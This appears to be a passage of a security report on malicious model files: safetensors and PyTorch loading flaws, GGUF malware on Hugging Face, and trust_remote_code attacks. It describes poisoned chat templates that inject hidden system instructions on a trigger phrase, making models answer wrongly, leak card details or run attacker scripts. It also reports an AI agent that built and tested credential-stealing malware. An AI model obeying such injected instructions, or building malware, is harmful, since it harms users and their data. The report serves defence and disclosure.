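The auditors also found that programs could interpret the same header differently. If the header lists a tensor twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from one signed file. Hugging Face responded by documenting that duplicates are forbidden. The documentation also warns that some other programs may not enforce the rule. The auditors had recommended replacing JSON with a stricter binary table in a future version, but the format still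 uses JSON.

By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It had also banned empty tensors, as the auditors suggested, but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. The audit is reassuring about the main library, but it was short and did not cover the many other programs that now read safetensors files.

### Who runs safetensors and who uses it

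Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 8 April 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. They are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. PyTorch 2.8 had already added safetensors support to its tool for saving models spread over several machines, according to its release notes.

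Hugging Face calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on its site, but Ohayon and colleagues report that over two quarters, its users uploaded more pickle-based files (over 1.3 million) than safetensors files (about 900,000).

Pickle looks more common in these figures than in Qin and colleagues' study of popular new repositories, partly because Ohayon and colleagues counted files, and one repository can hold many. Also, some pickle files contain no weights. Hugging Face's transformers library automatically saves a model's training settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`, so a publisher who releases the weights as safetensors can still upload a pickle file without meaning to.

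### How weights-only loading works

PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model as a state dict, a dictionary that gives each tensor a name. Rebuilding a state dict takes only a few functions, so PyTorch can refuse all others. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that weights-only loading permits the functions and classes needed for ordinary state dicts, along with some basic types. Weights-only loading also cannot import new code while reading a file.

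Python's normal pickle machine imports whatever function a GLOBAL instruction names. Comments in PyTorch's source code explain that the restricted version looks the name up in a fixed dictionary instead. The two files from the ModelScan example show the difference:

| Function named in the file | In the dictionary? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Yes | Loading continues |
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Yes | Loading continues |
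| `posix.system` | No | Loading stops with an error |

The clean model loads normally, but the altered model fails at `posix.system`, before REDUCE can call it. The restricted machine also limits other instructions. For instance, the one that appends an item is supposed to work only on lists.

Weights-only loading also avoids the differences between scanner and loader that let malicious files past picklescan, because the same program checks and loads the file. This works only if every file goes through the restricted unpickler.

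Weights-only loading was optional at first. In November 2024, mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that it would become the default in PyTorch 2.6. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4 because it would break some existing programs.

### Flaws in weights-only loading

On 18 April 2025, a vulnerability report showed that a malicious file could run code even with PyTorch's weights-only loading switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's security documentation had described weights-only loading as safe (OSV's *PyTorch* reproduces the report).

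The cause appears to have been a second route through the loading function. The function could pass files in PyTorch's TorchScript format, which stores a model's program as well as its weights, to a separate loader that did not apply the restrictions. The developers closed this route in version 2.6, so users who had updated were already protected when the flaw became public. Users of older versions were vulnerable even if they had turned on restricted loading.

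Zhou found another serious flaw, which became public on 27 January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates it 8.8. The attacker did not need a forbidden function. The restricted loader accepted an instruction for filling in a dictionary even when the object was not a dictionary, and it did not check whether a tensor's stated size matched the data in the file. Either mistake could corrupt memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit to run code. PyTorch fixed both in version 2.10.0.

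The safetensors auditors had found a similar mismatch between stated and actual sizes in 2023. It would only have crashed the program, because Hugging Face's library is written in Rust, which checks for reads past the end of the data. An allowlist of functions does not provide that protection. PyTorch's documentation had said in October 2025 that memory corruption might still be possible with weights-only loading. It also warns that a malicious file can make a program crash or run out of resources.

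Fixes can take a long time to reach users. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable to the January flaw. One was version 2.6.0, the first to use weights-only loading by default.

PyTorch has other loaders, which need their own protection. In August 2026, DepScope, a site that collects bug reports, listed an unfixed flaw in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads `.pt2` files. An exploit was public, but an attacker needed local access to the computer to use it.

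The replaced-module attack in *ShadowPickle* evaded weights-only loading in yet another way, by altering a permitted function on the victim's computer beforehand.

### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

A short allowlist also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues, who developed PickleBall, found that weights-only loading refused about 15% of the pickle models they tested. The rate was much lower for the text-generation models in the ShadowPickle test, which usually come as plain state dicts. Other libraries save whole objects, and loading these requires functions that PyTorch's allowlist doesn't include.

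Adding every library's functions to one long list would help attackers as well as users. PickleBall instead makes a separate list for each library, in two steps:

1. It analyses the library's source code, without running it, to work out which classes and functions a genuine model from that library could need.
2. It replaces Python's pickle loader with one that permits only those classes and functions.

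When loading a model made with YOLO's software, PickleBall would permit the functions that this software uses to rebuild its models, but it would not permit them for a model from an unrelated library.

PickleBall correctly loaded 79.8% of the harmless models in its test and blocked all the malicious ones. Its failure rate of about 20% is not directly comparable to the 15% for weights-only loading, because the two figures come from different sets of models. On PickleBall's test set, the best existing restricted loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

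One refusal in five is still a lot for everyday use, and somebody has to prepare a list for every library. Ohayon and colleagues criticise PickleBall for its complex setup and for needing models already known to be harmless. The perfect score against malicious models doesn't rule out an attacker combining permitted functions into something harmful.

### Why people still use pickle

Many older models exist only as pickle files, and their publishers may no longer maintain them. Someone who depends on such a model has to load the old file at least once, even if only to convert it.

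Pickle is also convenient because it lets a library such as scikit-learn save a complete model as one object, including its settings and data preparation steps. Safetensors stores only the tensors, so the library's developers would have to write code to save the other parts separately and reassemble the model.

Instructions for fixing a failed load can lead users to switch off the protection. When weights-only loading refuses a file, PyTorch's error message gives users two options: load the file without the restriction, or permit the specific function that caused the error. According to the message, the first option "will likely succeed" but could let the file run any code, so users should choose it only if they trust the source. It also takes less effort than the second, and PyTorch's documentation recommends it for old files that contain a whole model object.

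Users who see the warning have to judge the source themselves, and many have no good way to do that. A signature from a publisher they know would help. Without one, they may be relying on little more than an account name they recognise.

PyTorch can list the classes and functions in a file that are not on the allowlist, so a user can look them up before permitting any. The list may be incomplete, because a file can build some types while it loads. Users can also permit a function for a single load, which is safer than permitting it for the rest of the program.

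A company can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 on its computers to force weights-only loading whenever a program calls PyTorch's standard loading function, even if the program's author switched it off. Some programs will then fail, but the company can deal with those one at a time.

### The danger of converting a pickle file

A program that converts an old model to safetensors first has to load the pickle file. If the file is malicious, its code can run during loading.

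Dahlgren and colleagues found this problem in Hugging Face's conversion script, which loaded files without restrictions. They warned that if Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code there. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran it that way. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the script. Dahlgren and colleagues then marked the finding as resolved.

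A warning can help a person who is about to convert a file, but not an automatic service that converts files from strangers. Hugging Face ran such a service. When a user asked it to convert a model, a bot would propose adding the safetensors copy to the model's repository.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service. Code in a malicious pickle file could run during conversion and steal the bot's access token. The attacker could then use the token to propose changes to other repositories in the bot's name. An owner who expected a routine conversion might accept a file with altered weights. The attack could also expose the tokens of people who used the service to convert private models.

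PyTorch 2.6 later made weights-only loading the default. This removes much of the risk in the script that the auditors examined, because the script did not specify how to load the file. A converter that turns the restriction off to handle old models would still be exposed.

Bob should therefore convert an untrusted file on a computer that has no network connection and holds no passwords or tokens. He should use weights-only loading if the file permits it. If malicious code runs during the conversion, the safetensors file can't carry that code to other users, but the code could have changed the weights.

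The safetensors copy also has a new digest, so Alice's signature on the pickle file doesn't cover it. This problem is easier to solve than for quantized models because an ordinary conversion copies the numbers without rounding them. A second person who repeats the conversion on a separate computer should get exactly the same tensors. Ideally, Alice would convert the model herself and sign the result.

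### ONNX and Keras

ONNX and the newer Keras format store a description of the model's architecture as well as its weights. This makes them more convenient than safetensors, but the program that loads them has to interpret more of the file.

An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of mostly standard operations and cannot name an arbitrary Python function for the program to call. A publisher can use custom operations, but the user has to install the code for them separately. Flaws in the software that reads ONNX files can still cause harm. In CVE-2024-27318, for example, a model could refer to data outside its own folder, exposing other files on the computer.

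Keras's newer `.keras` format can still contain Lambda layers with Python code. A setting called safe mode, which is on by default, is meant to refuse them. Researchers found several ways around it in 2025:

| Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | A file's description of the model could make Keras call functions from outside the library |
| CVE-2025-8747 | After Keras restricted such calls, an attacker could still misuse functions within Keras itself |
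| CVE-2025-9906 | A file could turn safe mode off while it was loading |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode for files in the older H5 format |

Keras's developers fixed all four, but each fix dealt with one particular route to running code, and the format still allows code. The safetensors format has no way to specify code to run, so its readers don't need a safe mode.

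## Malware on Hugging Face in November 2026: GGUF files and loading scripts

A format that can't call functions protects users from malicious pickle files, but attackers can also spread malware through a registry in other ways. In November 2026, researchers reported two such methods on Hugging Face. Some attackers used GGUF files, which contain no pickle instructions, and others put harmful code in the Python files that some models need to load.

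### What Malspark's scan found

On 26 November, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 226,310 of them held GGUF files. The scan also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts:

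| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Carried a hidden Windows program and asked the user to run a command that started it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Instructed AI agents to download and run a script |

Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün notes, although the report's title describes these 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims". Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The number may be much smaller than 2,428, because loading the models did no harm by itself. Mir2k's attack worked only if someone copied and ran the command, and timdedid's worked only if an AI agent had permission to run commands.

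The five repositories are about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. This is a minimum, because the scan checked only for certain tricks. Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects these attacks, and so has a reason to draw attention to them. But some of the evidence is easy to check. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a model on Ollama had the same SHA-256 digest as one of the malicious files. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but the Ollama copy was still available and showed 173 downloads.

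### Two hiding places in a GGUF file

A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a table of each tensor's position, and then the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the tables point to. An attacker can therefore add a program after the last tensor, and the model will load and work as usual. The safetensors library would reject a safetensors file altered this way because the tensors must exactly fill the space after the header.

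Comparing a file's actual length with its expected length can reveal the extra data. Suppose the weights start at byte 6 million and the last tensor ends 5,600 million bytes later. The file should then be about 5,606 million bytes long. If it is 5,618 million bytes long, it has about 12 million extra bytes after the last tensor.

In one model, Mir2k disguised the program by adding half a megabyte of filler after it, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. A check of the file's length would still have worked in both cases.

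The second hiding place is the chat template, which can add sentences that never appear in the chat window. In the timdedid models, the template added a false system instruction if the user's latest message contained the words "What is". The instruction was for any agent that could use PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, to fetch a script from the internet and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

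Programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that has no access to the operating system. This stops templates from running commands themselves, but the timdedid template only had to add text to get the agent to run them. Switching to safetensors doesn't remove the danger either, because those models have the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Laboratory tests of poisoned templates

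Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then measured how well such templates work on 18 language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model factual questions and used the phrase "please answer precisely" as the trigger. When a prompt contained this phrase, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked 500 questions in each of four conditions, with a clean or a poisoned template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no trigger, and 15% with the poisoned template and the trigger. The wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones. For example, a model answered "a medical doctor"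 instead of a priest when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become.

Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average when only the trigger or only the poisoned template was present. Users cannot detect the attack by testing the model without the trigger, because the poisoned template produces exactly the same text as the clean one until the trigger appears.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models included it in about 90% of answers when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment, and 67% when told to encode it.

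The researchers also tested three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, the attack's success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5%. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine offers no protection, because every engine runs the template before the text reaches the model. This may not fully hold for Ollama, which uses a different template language, according to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026). If a GGUF model has no template in that language, Ollama picks the closest match from its own library, which could replace a poisoned template with a clean one. But users can't count on this, because the attack worked on Ollama in the tests and someone who publishes a model there can supply a poisoned template in Ollama's language.

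Poisoned templates are more dangerous when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and bank payments. The agents carried out the attacker's task in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases with the trigger, and in less than 1% without it. Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest rate, often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, rather than refusing the attacker's instruction.

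Two small demonstrations used popular agent software. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. In five trials, a developer asked a coding agent to make an application "production ready", and the agent added a link to an outside script without mentioning it.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, did little to help. They are designed to separate untrusted content from the system's own instructions, but a poisoned template puts the attacker's text among those instructions. One defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

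### Mir2k from day to day

Fogel and colleagues poisoned the template before they uploaded each model. Mir2k uploaded the hidden program first and changed the templates later:

| Date | What Mir2k did | Hidden program | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty, and began uploading the two models | Present | Clean |
| 24 November | Uploaded more model files | Present | Clean |
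| 26 November | Replaced both templates, then replaced them again | Present | Poisoned |

The empty repositories were named after models that people expected to be released soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k may have planned to fill them when users started searching for those names.

The new templates made the model begin every answer with a PowerShell command. Running the command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version worked only if the file was in a particular folder, and Mir2k replaced it the same day with one that searched more widely. The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

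People who downloaded a model before 26 November have the program on their disks but not the template that prompts them to run it. Disabling the repositories did not remove the program or the template from anyone's computer.

### How the usual defences would have fared

A scan on 22 November could have found the hidden program but not a poisoned template, because the templates were still clean. To catch the whole attack, a registry would have to check the length of each GGUF file, read its template and repeat both checks after every change. Hugging Face starts a scan at each commit, so the new templates should have triggered one. But according to ThreatRoundup, neither the antivirus nor the pickle scanners flagged the files.

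File size may be part of the reason. In July, Hugging Face's documentation said that the site ran every file through a malware scanner, but KIberblick reports that by late November the company promised this only for files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion parameters, like Mir2k's most popular one, usually exceeds that limit even in a 4-bit version. The scanners miss poisoned templates regardless of file size because none of them checks the template, according to the summary of a conference talk at OWASP (2026), a software security organisation. Fogel and colleagues had several poisoned models on Hugging Face during their study, and a completed scan of one raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to fixing it when the paper appeared.

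The attacker published both versions, so a signature would have proved only that they came from the same publisher. Signing would have protected Bob only if he had limited himself to models from a short list of trusted signers. For GGUF models, that list would usually have to include the people who convert models to the format as well as the original developers.

Repeating the conversion from the source weights would have revealed more, since a legitimate conversion does not add a Windows program. The comparison would have to cover the entire file, because comparing only the tensors, as Liu and Tsai did in their trial, would have missed both of Mir2k's hiding places.

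Pinning a digest means accepting only a file that matches it. If Bob had pinned the version of 24 November, his software would have rejected the poisoned version of 26 November. The hidden program would still have been on his disk, but the model's output would not have included a request to start it. If he had first downloaded the model that day, he would have pinned the poisoned version. The protection therefore depends on how well the file was inspected before its digest was pinned.

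### Checking and replacing templates

Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the GGUF file and comparing it with the one the original developer published. Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a poisoned one, so it is important to check the file itself. Without the comparison, the malicious lines may be hard to spot, because the attack took fewer than ten lines in the researchers' tests and templates can run to hundreds.

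The comparison will also flag harmless changes, since many companies add their own instructions or safety rules to templates. The researchers therefore suggest that registries search for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker who knows about the search could disguise the code.

Human review of templates could be practical. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 different templates. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 520 hours. After that, the registry would need to review only new templates, and it could label any it hadn't yet approved.

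Users can protect themselves without waiting for registries to act. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies use a template they have reviewed instead of the one in the file. This would have stopped both the Mir2k and timdedid attacks, although Mir2k's hidden program would have stayed on the disk.

The gguf-radar tool also builds a clean copy of the file with the same weights. A company would then have to sign or pin the new copy. KIberblick had not tested the tool and noted that its repository dated only from 27 November. It advised users to read the code first and run it in isolation.

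### The trust_remote_code setting

When publishers supply Python files for a new model design, they list them in the configuration file. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. The files run before the library reads any weights, whatever the weights' format, and have the same permissions as the user's own program, so they can read its passwords and files.

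*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this option and similar ones on several model-sharing sites, and describes it as a critical security concern. But publishers of new designs would find it hard to do without, because users would then have to wait for the library's developers to add support for each one.

On 24 November, JFrog reported an attack that relied on this setting. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had published a model that looked like a version of Llama 3.2, with a configuration file that pointed to malicious Python files. The files collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

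The malware first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the computer that had created it. The data it sent out showed that an AI agent was testing its own work. The agent belonged to ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, but it could not identify the person directing it. ARTEX is widely available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, most of which appeared after GitHub had removed the software.

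The first model also contained two malicious pickle files and a template that tried to run commands. PyTorch's weights-only loading blocks the pickle files, and the Transformers library blocks the template. Neither protection applies to the Python files once the user has allowed them to run.

Five hours later, the account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim.

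An earlier attack lasted longer. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October the security company Pluto Security described 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. Most posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 model and installed cryptocurrency-mining software once the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular one had 28,412 downloads but contained no real model. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners on Hugging Face did not flag it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code did. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

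Pluto Security also warned that the download count is not a count of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests a much smaller operation than the download count does.

### Flaws that bypassed the setting

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent these attacks, but researchers disclosed several flaws in 2026 that let a repository run code anyway. They affected Transformers and Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media:

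| Flaw | Library | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | A model's configuration could make the library fetch and run code from another repository |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | For one type of model, LightGlue, the model's own configuration overrode the user's setting |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The safety check and the loader disagreed about whether a repository contained custom code |
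| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | A repository could change between the check and the loading of the code |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | The check missed custom code in other cases, such as loading from a copy on the user's disk |

The first flaw had the widest potential reach because it worked through the standard command for loading a language model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), Pluto Security, which reported the flaw, found it only in versions from 4.56.0 onwards, and only on computers that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security estimates that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times in six months. That figure includes downloads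 to computers without the package, so the number of exposed computers was far lower.

Hugging Face fixed this flaw on 4 March, more than two months before the advisory appeared on 24 May. The LightGlue flaw became public on 3 June. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) rates its severity 7.7 out of 10 and lists version 5.2.0 as affected.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes the three Diffusers flaws to the same cause. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could make the content checked differ from the content loaded. Picklescan's archive flaws had worked in much the same way. For CVE-2026-45804, the two steps were about 0.3 seconds apart, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded the model. Requesting one exact commit should prevent that attack, since both steps would then use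 the same version.

Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May. The security company Zafran, which published the flaws on 27 July, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers. Mascellino writes that Hugging Face had acknowledged the Transformers flaw but does not mention a fix.

Updating the libraries closes the known gaps. A company can limit the damage from unknown ones by loading new models on a machine that holds no passwords or access keys. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. That rule would have stopped the malware in JFrog's report from sending out what it had stolen, even if a user had allowed its code to run.
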